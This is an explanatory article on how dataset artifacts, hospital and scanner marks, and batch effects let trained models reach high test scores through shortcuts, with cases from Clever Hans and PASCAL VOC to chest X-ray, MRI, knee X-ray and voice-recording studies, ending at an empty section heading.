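# Dataset artifacts and confounds mistaken for scientific discoveries in trained models

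## How a trained model can produce a false discovery

Machine learning means fitting a computer program, called a model, to many solved examples until it can give answers for new ones. Doctors and scientists use such models to predict whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, which stretch of DNA a protein will bind, or which bacteria an antibiotic will kill. Many also hope to learn from models that predict well, so they examine which parts of the data the predictions depend on and publish those parts as a finding about disease, genes or molecules.

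A trained model can produce a false discovery when its predictions depend on something that merely accompanied the right answer in the data, such as the hospital that took the scan or the laboratory that prepared the sample. Although the predictions are correct, the published finding is a spurious discovery, meaning a claim about nature, drawn from a trained model, that actually describes how somebody gathered the data. Psychologists found the same problem in animals long before anyone trained a neural network, and their best-known case gave the problem its nickname and its basic method of detection.

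### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, and he answered questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 he appeared to add, divide, read, spell, work out weekdays from dates and identify musical notes. Thousands of people watched him, including experienced trick-trainers, and none spotted a regular signal. Strangers could get correct answers from him even when von Osten was absent, which seemed to rule out fraud. That September an informal commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported no sign of deliberate tricks.

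Oskar Pfungst, who worked with the psychologist Carl Stumpf, ran the decisive experiments that October and November and published them in German in 1907. *Clever Hans* (1911), the English translation, describes how he first varied what the questioner knew. He showed Hans cards with numerals on them and had him tap out the numbers. Hans got 98% of 42 cards right when the questioner knew the number, but 8% of 49 when nobody present could see the card. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that fatigue could not explain the failures. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans answered correctly in 3 of 31 trials, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total.

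Hans was therefore getting help, and Pfungst next changed what the horse could see. He fitted large blinders and had the questioner stand either out of sight or in view. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the difference. In an earlier test with smaller blinders, nobody could tell in 39 of the 108 trials whether Hans had peered round the edge. He got 72% of those 39 right, and von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that Hans needed no visual sign.

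The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number, the questioner's head involuntarily jerked up by a tiny amount, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind had the same result. The experiment also explained why Hans sometimes seemed to reconsider his answer, which had impressed audiences. If the jerk came a moment late, his hoof wavered on its way back.

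In his trials, Pfungst kept the horse, the questions and the tapping the same, and changed only whether the questioner knew the answer or was visible to the horse. The horse's performance changed with the cue, so the cue explained it. The same method of varying the suspected cue while holding the task fixed works for any system that gives right answers for unknown reasons. Researchers now call it a Clever Hans effect when a model gives right answers by using cues unrelated to the task it seems to perform.

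### Labels, tests and shortcuts

A model learns from labelled examples, such as scans marked "sick" or "healthy", or photographs marked "horse" or "no horse". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. To check that the model has done more than memorise, developers test it on examples held back from training. Most use a random split, which shuffles the data and divides it into training and test sets without regard to where the samples came from. A common measure of performance on the test set is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect ranking.

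A confound is a property of how the data were collected or sampled that correlates with the label, so a model can use it in place of the intended signal. Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for a common cause of two things, and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends reserving it for that meaning. Machine-learning papers often use it for the misleading feature itself. The survey also distinguishes misleading correlations that exist in the world from those that come only from sampling. For example, waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so a classifier can use the background to tell them apart. A photographer's signature that appears on every waterbird picture and no landbird picture is a correlation that comes only from sampling.

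A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the available data because of a confound and fails when the confound is gone. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general treatment and illustrates it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use position, so it scored well on new pictures arranged in the same way but fell to random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well (shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in those pictures showed that the person who set the task intended shape.

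Researchers only partly understand why networks learn shortcuts so often. Training rewards correct outputs regardless of how the model reaches them. *Navigating Shortcuts* also points to simplicity, since training tends to find whichever rule is easier to learn, and to noise, since a clear confound predicts the label better than a faint real signal. The noise problem should worry scientists most, because they build models to find faint signals. A bigger dataset does not solve the problem, because large collections also contain systematic biases, as Geirhos and colleagues note.

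"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" repeats a colleague's anecdote about rats that seemed to tell subtle colours apart in a maze but were really smelling the paint. It then adapts the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's advice about animals to machine learning, saying that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its results.

### The watermark on the horse pictures

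The best-known machine case also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to rank such systems. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises and weighs many small texture measurements. The other was a deep neural network already trained on a much larger image collection. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had first reported the comparison in *Analyzing Classifiers*, using average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures containing an object above pictures without it. On horses, the older classifier scored 80.45% and the network 81.60%, a negligible gap.

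The team then drew attribution maps. An attribution map gives each part of an input (a pixel, a DNA base, a gene) a score meant to show how much it contributed to the model's output. There are several ways to compute one, as Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, set out: some methods disturb the input and watch the output, others follow its slope, and others divide it up. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse maps, belongs to the last kind. It starts from the output f(x) and passes it backwards through the model one layer at a time. Each unit hands its share to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they supplied, until every pixel p holds a relevance score R_p. Nothing is lost on the way, so the pixel scores add up to the output:

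Σ_p R_p = f(x)

Coloured in and laid over the photograph, the scores make a heatmap.

The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The older classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text gave the photographer's source. About one fifth of the horse pictures carried this tag, and it was distinctive of them. Researchers dispute how much a heatmap can establish alone, so the main evidence is a test like Pfungst's, in which the team edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's horse score dropped sharply, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

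The preprint of the same work, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), describes other cues the older classifier used. Many of the remaining horse pictures came from show-jumping events, and in those it relied on the hurdles. It recognised boats mostly by the water beneath them, and labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. The tags had gone unnoticed in a standard benchmark for almost a decade.

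The neural network had a fault too. Its input had to be square, so the researchers had padded the edges of the pictures, and for aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue sky. The network used the padding as evidence of an aeroplane, and changing the padding method strongly changed its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this only when they used a program to group similar heatmaps. Inspecting heatmaps for all twenty categories by eye had not revealed it.

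### From a test score to a claim about nature

This kind of error does little harm with horses, because everyone knows what a horse looks like and can see that something is wrong when a heatmap highlights a line of text. A scientist using a model to find out something new has no such check. According to the preprint, when people don't know what a decision should be based on but can trust the system, they may infer new knowledge from its explanation. Its example is a classifier that finds the places where cells cut and rejoin genetic messages, and whose heatmaps point to the DNA patterns that matter.

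That argument depends on trusting the model, and in practice the trust comes from a test score. False discoveries therefore tend to develop in the same order. A model scores highly on held-out data, so its developers conclude that it has found a real regularity and draw a map to see which one. The map highlights a few regions or genes, and an expert can usually think of a reason why some of them might matter. The developers then report that these features drive the disease. But the high score shows only that something in the data predicts the label, and the map, if it is faithful, shows what that something is. Neither shows whether it would still predict the label in data collected another way.

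Bach and colleagues asked whether high test accuracy is a sign that a model has extracted meaningful features, and their horse results show that it is weak evidence. For sheep, the scores gave some warning. The older classifier scored 49.58% and the network 74.04%, and the maps showed that the older classifier relied on wool texture and surrounding grass. For horses, the two models scored about the same, but only one relied mainly on the horses themselves.

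### Two hospitals

A model can perform well on a diagnostic task by learning a confound instead of signs of disease. Suppose researchers collect scans from two hospitals. Hospital A is a referral centre, where 400 of 1,000 patients have the disease. Hospital B runs a screening programme, where 20 of 1,000 have it. The hospitals' scanners leave slightly different marks on the images. A model learns to recognise only these marks, and gives every patient from A a high score and every patient from B a low one.

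| Hospital | Sick | Healthy | Model's output | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 600 | "sick" for everyone | 0.5 |
| B | 20 | 980 | "healthy" for everyone | 0.5 |
| Both together | 420 | 1,580 | depends only on the hospital | 0.79 |

The model correctly flags 400 of the 420 sick patients (95%) and wrongly flags 600 of the 1,580 healthy ones (38%). The AUROC is the fraction of sick-healthy pairs in which the model scores the sick patient higher, with ties counting half. There are 663,600 such pairs. In 392,000 of them, the sick patient is at A and the healthy one at B, and the model ranks them correctly. In 12,000, the hospitals are reversed and the ranking is wrong. In the remaining 259,600, both patients are at the same hospital, so their scores tie. The AUROC is therefore (392,000 + 129,800) / 663,600, or about 0.79. Within either hospital, every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5.

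A paper could report that 0.79 as moderate success, but the model wouldn't help a doctor at hospital A because it flags every patient there.

Now shuffle the 2,000 patients and train on half. The test half will contain about 500 patients from each hospital, some 200 of them sick at A and 10 at B, and the hospital-reading model will again score about 0.79. A causal diagram shows why it must. An arrow means "influences":

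```
              hospital
             /        \
            v          v
        disease    scanner marks
            |          |
            v          |
   signs of disease    |
             \        /
              v      v
               image
```

The arrow from hospital to disease means that hospitals admit different patients, not that they make people ill. Two routes lead from the image back to the disease. One runs through the signs of disease, which is the route the researchers care about. The other runs through the scanner marks to the hospital, and from there to the disease. A random split keeps every arrow at the same strength in the training and test sets, so a rule that relies on scanner marks in training also works in testing. The test would catch a model that had merely memorised 1,000 patients, but it cannot show which route a model uses, because each route predicts the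 label as well in testing as in training.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, put the condition formally. They divide an image into features that the disease causes, x_Z, and features that reveal which group the patient belongs to, x_A. The data are unbiased with respect to the label y if

p(y | x_Z) = p(y | x_Z, x_A)

so that anyone who has the signs of disease gains nothing from the group. The two hospitals break this badly: an ambiguous shadow on a scan from A is far more likely to mean disease than the same shadow on a scan from B. Unequal rates of disease are only one way to break it. The disease can also look different in the two groups, for instance because one clinic refers patients for ultrasound at a later stage. Or the labelling can differ, for instance when software extracts diagnoses from written reports and does it less well in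 one language than in another. Because these biases lie in the data, even a model that made no errors on such a dataset would reproduce them.

Their analysis implies that if the group carried useful information in training, and the test data come from the same distribution, as they do in a random split, a model forced to ignore the group must do worse on the test. The two hospitals show the same effect. A detector that relied on the signs of disease, and was right about 70% of the sick and 70% of the healthy in each hospital, would have an AUROC of 0.70 both overall and within each hospital. A developer choosing by the pooled test score would discard it in favor of the model that relies on scanner marks.

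A confound must also be detectable in the input for a model to use it. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to predict patients' sex, age or race from medical images, in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The average AUROC ranged from 0.64 for sex in one set of retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. They then trained disease classifiers on data in which a quarter of the sick patients in one group were relabelled as healthy, and tested them on clean labels. When the group was hard to predict from the image (an AUROC below 0.9), the disease classifiers' accuracy did not fall significantly. When the group was easier to predict, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group, and it fell more the easier the group was to predict. Every attribute tested on chest X-rays could be predicted with an AUROC above 0.9, so models trained on chest X-rays are likely to be vulnerable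 to this problem.

The hospital where a patient was scanned can be good evidence for a prediction without supporting a discovery about the disease. Patients at A are more likely to be sick, so taking the hospital into account makes predictions more accurate for as long as the two hospitals go on admitting the same kinds of patient. But a researcher who wants to know what the disease looks like has no use for the scanner's marks. Whether a correlation counts as spurious therefore depends on the purpose, which nobody can determine from the dataset alone. Jones and Glocker point out that for any set of training data, someone could draw opposing causal diagrams that fit it equally well. Researchers need outside knowledge to tell that the marks come from the scanner, and they usually get it from people who know how the data were gathered.

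### Leakage is a different fault

Data leakage also inflates test scores, and people often confuse it with confounding. The form that matters most for scans and samples is when test cases are duplicates or near-duplicates of training cases. If a patient has four X-rays and a random split puts three in the training set and one in the test set, a model can recognise the ribcage and repeat the diagnosis it learned in training. Keeping all of a patient's images on the same side of the split prevents this.

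That remedy does not help in the two-hospital example. All 2,000 patients are different people with one scan each, so there is no leakage, and the AUROC is still 0.79. Testing on new patients would distinguish leakage from confounding by hospital. If the researchers collected another 2,000 patients from A and B, a score based on memorized patients would collapse, while one based on the hospital would stay about the same as long as the disease rates did. To detect reliance on the hospital, the test has to change the link between hospital and disease, or use a grouped split, which keeps all the samples from one hospital on the same side of the split.

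The medical-imaging benchmark *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) handles leakage and confounding separately. It deals with leakage by splitting the medical training and validation images by patient. To check for confounding, it tests every model on three versions of the test data. The first is the original, the second is balanced so that the confound has no correlation with the label, and the third is inverted so that 95% of the cases are combinations that were rare in training. A model that has avoided the shortcut should do about equally well on all three. The hospital-reading model would score 0.79 on the original, 0.5 if both hospitals had the same share of sick patients, and 0.21 if hospitals A and B swapped their shares.

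## Hospital, scanner and recording marks in medical data

Researchers often pool scans from several places, as with the invented hospitals A and B, because one hospital rarely sees enough patients with a particular disease. A real scan carries many marks of where it came from. Technicians place a small metal letter at the edge of a chest X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and hospitals use different letters in different places. Staff may add text or arrows, or black out a name. They also position patients differently. X-rays usually pass from back to front through a patient who can stand, but often from front to back through one who is too ill to leave the ward and needs a portable machine, which changes how the shoulders and heart look. Each manufacturer's equipment adds its own sensor noise, and its software processes and compresses the image in its own way.

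Radiologists learn to ignore these marks, but a network may use any of them as a shortcut. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on chest X-ray models, also lists patients' age, sex and body size, and devices such as pacemakers and tubes, as causes of shortcuts.

### Reading the hospital instead of the lungs

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much a pneumonia detector depends on where an X-ray came from. Their 158,323 chest X-rays came from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

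The team trained a convolutional neural network on NIH and Mount Sinai images together, with no patient in both the training and test sets. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from those two sources combined, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone. On images from Indiana, which had supplied no training data, the network scored 0.815. A confound-only model, which ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, scored 0.861.

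A network trained to identify an image's source hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. The researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions to find which ones identified the source. On average, about 36 regions were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty. The metal letter had a particularly strong influence, but other regions would still have identified the hospital if the letter had been painted out.

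A model's ability to identify the hospital does not prove that the pneumonia detector used that information. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues kept the task the same and varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the two hospitals varied. The last column below gives the AUROC from predicting pneumonia using the hospital alone, calculated as for hospitals A and B.

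| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, new patients from both | AUROC, Indiana | Hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |

When the two training hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. As the difference in rates grew, its score at the training hospitals rose by as much as 0.16, but its score in Indiana did not improve.

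The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The network trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), so pooling did not obviously harm its performance there. But pooling made the network's score on data from its own training hospitals a worse guide to how it would do elsewhere. The team could not say what made the hospitals so different. Many Mount Sinai patients were seriously ill, but the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays also counted pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, so some of the hospital's 34.2% pneumonia rate reflects a looser definition.

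Training and using a model in one hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a single error in 6,254 images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose images were stored with black and white reversed and had distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by eye. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department was a possible shortcut, but a poor one. More than nine in ten of these X-rays came from the wards, and ranking patients by department alone gives an AUROC of only about 0.51. Because a model can detect a cue perfectly and still gain little from it, the experiment with the five sets of patients is better evidence than the network that named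 hospitals.

### When each diagnosis comes from its own source

In 2020 many groups published networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients existed yet, so developers took the positive cases from one collection and the negative cases from another. Any difference between the collections then matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). They rebuilt the published detectors to find out what the networks had learned.

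Their first dataset was built in the usual way. Its 408 COVID-19 images came from an online collection that volunteers had assembled from scientific papers' figures and from websites, and its negative images from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used. The second dataset also took its positives and negatives from separate repositories, gathered at different times and from different sets of hospitals. It had seemed safer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain and one research team had published them.

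Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it, but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from their own dataset and badly on images from outside it, which the team had not expected. Simpler models, which some researchers expect to pick up fewer shortcuts, showed the same drop. Different definitions of COVID-19 in the two datasets might have caused the drop, since published figures tend to show obvious cases while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

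To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues drew attribution maps with a method called expected gradients. It compares an image x with many reference images x′, here X-rays without COVID-19. For each reference it moves from x′ to x in small steps and records how strongly the model's output f responds to each pixel i along the way. The pixel's score is the average

A_i = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i]

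over the references and over positions α between 0 and 1. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many highlighted laterality markers, arrows, the corners of the picture or the diaphragm, where radiologists do not usually look for COVID-19.

The team then trained two image-generating networks. One altered negative X-rays until a rival network could not distinguish them from positive ones, and the other did the reverse. To discourage needless changes, training also penalised the pair when converting an image to the other class and back did not restore the original. The generators darkened or lightened the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, so the data did contain signs of the disease. They also added and removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the images' borders. The original detectors reliably switched their predictions when given the altered X-rays.

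DeGrave and colleagues got the most direct evidence by editing X-rays by hand. They swapped the laterality markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The detector's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score as much, and none lowered the positive image's score as much. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive images, and the odds rose about 700-fold. These are single examples, but they agree with the maps, the generated images and the drop on outside data.

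The outside test was also an incomplete check. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the beam entered from the front or the back, equally well in both datasets, and the difference in patient position also appeared in both. A detector relying on those features would keep some of its score in a new hospital without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their models' performance.

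Training a network to ignore the source of an image, a common remedy for confounding, also fails in the worst case. If the source and the diagnosis match perfectly, a network that ignores one must ignore the other, as Janizek notes in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). The solution has to come from the data, and in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study collect both positive and negative cases.

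A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, offers some support. It describes networks that each look for one kind of shortcut. If such a detector can separate COVID-19 cases from the rest, the shortcut is present in the dataset. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open dataset built by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. They could have missed kinds of shortcut they were not trained to find.

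Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from huge numbers of images without diagnostic labels, and train only a small classifier on top. The classifier can still mistake an image's source for a sign of disease, even though the large network never saw the misleading labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a model that had learned by matching medical images to text. They combined 2,597 NIH images with 535 from the online COVID-19 collection, which also included some negative cases. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on images from the online collection was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19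 in that collection as having the disease.

Kauffmann and colleagues found that PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model, matched pairs of COVID-19 X-rays by the writing on them. They had extended layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps, to show why a model treats two images as similar. The flaw probably came from pretraining, because a model that learns to match pictures to captions benefits from using any writing in the picture. The evidence for the X-rays is a relevance map and a breakdown of errors by source, but the team's direct intervention was on CLIP, a general model of the same type, using photographs of trucks. CLIP relied on a logo to recognise garbage trucks, and its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers pasted the logo onto every picture. The journal version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*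 (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2025), concludes that such effects are widespread. Many diagnostic tools can share one foundation model, so a flaw in that model can affect all of them.

### The slice a radiologist chose

A confound can also enter when an expert prepares the data. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) records the brain as a three-dimensional volume, but many public datasets contain only a few flat slices per patient, which somebody has to choose. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* reports that networks could classify the tumours in one such dataset with high accuracy even without information about the tumour itself. This is a signal-removed test, in which good performance reveals a shortcut because the part of the input that should matter is missing.

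The paper proposes that the radiologists' judgement had leaked into the choice of slices. A radiologist picks a slice that shows the tumour well, so a tumour at the base of the brain leads to a different slice from one near the top. If different kinds of tumour tend to grow in different places, a network can identify the kind from the surrounding anatomy. It would then seem to have learned what each tumour looks like, when it was relying on a slice chosen by an expert who already knew about the tumour. No other paper using the dataset had mentioned the problem.

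Separating patients between the training and test sets would not have exposed it, because the radiologists chose slices in the same way for every patient. Leakage is also a serious problem with MRI slices, but there separating patients does work. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, networks tested on slices from patients they had seen in training reached 95% accuracy even when the diagnoses were assigned at random. Accuracy fell to 50% when each patient's slices were kept in only one of the two sets.

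### Marks nobody can see

An observer could see the marker that the network used in the COVID-19 images, but the problem is harder when there is nothing obvious to see. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, showed this with more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease. They trained small networks to predict from the X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Zech's pooled network had the same score for pneumonia within NIH as these networks had for beer.

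The researchers chose beans and beer as outcomes to predict from knee X-rays because a finding would be absurd. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that they wrote the models were "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer". Readers might have accepted the same scores if the question had been about an early sign of arthritis. The networks also produced attribution maps to go with the scores, but *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls these maps spurious.

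The networks probably used a mixture of cues. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, they relied on confounds such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. ZME Science reports that other networks could predict a patient's sex (98.7%), clinical site (98.2%) and race (92.1%) from the same X-rays. Diet varies with all three, so a network could use them to estimate who drinks beer. The correlation would be real, but it would provide no information about knees.

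The team tried to even out the differences between images one at a time, but this was only marginally successful, and the networks switched to other patterns. They could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers caution that a network's ability to learn a variable does not show that it uses that variable when trained for something else. They did not separate the contributions of site, machine and patient to the beer score, so the study shows that a spurious discovery is easy to produce but does not fully explain this one.

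Machines of the same model can still leave different marks on their data. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examines this in photoacoustic imaging, a new technique that can map blood and oxygen by sending pulses of light into tissue and detecting the ultrasound they produce. The team compared four devices of a single model and found that each left its own signature. Laser energy and background noise differed, one device produced faint rings, and another had sensors that responded slightly too early.

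After they corrected the patient images for known faults, a statistical measure of how strongly the images depended on the device fell from 0.440 to 0.189. The same measure for disease was about 0.04 before and after, so the images still depended more on the device than on disease. A network could still tell two devices apart perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. On patches of tissue 3 millimetres square, recorded at a single wavelength, it scored 0.74.

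To see whether a disease classifier would use these signatures, Bender and colleagues trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries, usually in the legs. They controlled the correlation φ between device and diagnosis, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. In a balanced dataset, a φ of 0.5 in either direction means that 75% of the patients scanned on one device are sick, compared with 25% on the other. Networks trained with φ at −0.5 did well only on test data with the same or a stronger link, and got steadily worse as the link weakened and reversed. Networks trained with φ at 0 performed about equally on every test set. At a perfect correlation, the classifiers called every patient on one device sick and every patient on the other healthy.

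Sound recordings have the same weakness. Researchers hope to detect depression, Parkinson's disease and other conditions from a person's voice. An earlier team detected Alzheimer's disease with almost 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of recordings in the Pitt corpus. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) tested five more collections, giving a classifier the whole recording, only its first second, or only the stretches in which software detected no speech. The table shows results for unfiltered sound that a pretrained speech model had converted into numbers. The scores are weighted F1, which combines the share of cases a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names one. A perfect score is 1.

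| Collection | What the classifier predicted | Speakers | First second | Whole recording | Non-speech only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | dysarthria (slurred or weak speech) | 15 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | place of recording | 128 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

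Because UCLASS contains only people who stutter, Jouaiti and Ma used it to test whether a recording's sound reveals where it was made, and found that it does. Dysarthria classification worked slightly better with silence than with speech. The most influential features in one version of the dysarthria classifier measured loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker as well as on the voice.

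These results are weaker evidence than the Pitt figure. Jouaiti and Ma tested on about a fifth of the speakers, which for TORGO means three people. Dysarthria also affects breathing, so stretches without speech may contain some real signs of it. In DAIC-WOZ, 66 of the 275 people had depression, and a program that called everybody healthy would score about 0.66, so 0.74 is a small improvement, whether or not the recording includes speech. For MDVR-KCL, the score from silence was much lower than the score from the full recording. The clearest result comes from the first second of the DAIC-WOZ recordings, which contained no speech in 84% of them but gave the same score as the whole interview.

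### When a marker carries clinical information

Some of these marks are informative about the patient. In the Allen School account, DeGrave describes a hypothetical system that detects that a patient is elderly and therefore raises the probability of COVID-19, a shortcut he calls "not wrong per se". He objects that a doctor would expect the system to base its answer on the lungs and could not tell that it had relied on something else.

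The portable scanner is the strongest case. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* also describes portable scans taken lying down as highly correlated with severe disease. A model that assigns these scans a higher probability of pneumonia will be right more often. It may also work in other hospitals, since they use portable machines for the same reason. Zech and colleagues accept this, but warn that such a model may be of limited use to a clinician. The doctor who ordered the portable scan already knew that the patient was very ill, so a prediction based on the scanner type repeats that judgement while appearing to be new evidence.

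Another example is a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Many NIH X-rays labelled with pneumothorax already show the tube. A network that learned to spot tubes would score well on these images but could miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis. A marker is useful for prediction if it is present before anyone has made the diagnosis and if its link with the illness holds wherever the model is used. A portable scan often meets both conditions, but a chest tube fails the first. A program that sorts unread X-rays by urgency could therefore reasonably use the type of scanner.

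Predicting disease from the type of scanner or a hospital's mark on the image reveals nothing about the disease itself. Accurate predictions at other hospitals do not rule out this problem, because staff there also take portable machines to the sickest patients. Cues from the body can mislead too. Alzheimer's researchers often use software to remove the skull from brain scans, and *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* found that this step steered networks towards brain volume. Doctors have long known that brain volume is related to the disease, so a network that relied on it could predict correctly without revealing anything new about the tissue.

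Scanner type can be ruled out as an explanation for a model's accuracy only when it doesn't vary with the diagnosis. A researcher can compare sick and healthy patients who all had portable scans in the same department, on the same make of machine, and see how much of the AUROC remains. For Zech's pooled network, comparing patients within each hospital lowered the AUROC from 0.931 to 0.805 at one hospital and 0.733 at the other. Pathologists have the same problem with tissue slides, which carry traces of the hospital that prepared them.

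## Batch effects in tissue, molecular and brain data

A pathologist looking for cancer examines a very thin slice of tissue on a glass slide. The slice is nearly transparent, so a technician dyes it, usually with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. The shades depend on the strength of the dyes, the thickness of the slice and the time the tissue spent in preservative. These vary between laboratories, and the scanner that digitises the slide also leaves its own traces in the image, as X-ray machines do.

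Batch effects are systematic differences between samples caused by when, where or how people processed them. They are common in molecular data. The chemicals that laboratories use to extract DNA carry traces of bacterial DNA, and *The Cancer Microbiome Atlas* (2021) reports that the contaminating species in one large cancer collection form a distinct pattern for each centre that sequenced the samples. Mass spectrometers drift between calibrations. During a recording of brain activity, the electrodes dry out and the volunteer grows drowsy, so readings a minute apart resemble each other more than readings an hour apart.

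If every batch contains the same mixture of cases and controls, a batch effect only adds noise. It becomes a confound when the laboratory processes cases and controls separately, which happens easily because patients' samples often arrive before anyone has recruited healthy volunteers. If a laboratory runs 100 cancer samples in March and 100 healthy ones in June, any change in between, such as a new bottle of reagent, coincides exactly with diagnosis. A random split would not expose the problem, because the training and test sets would share the same confound.

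### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

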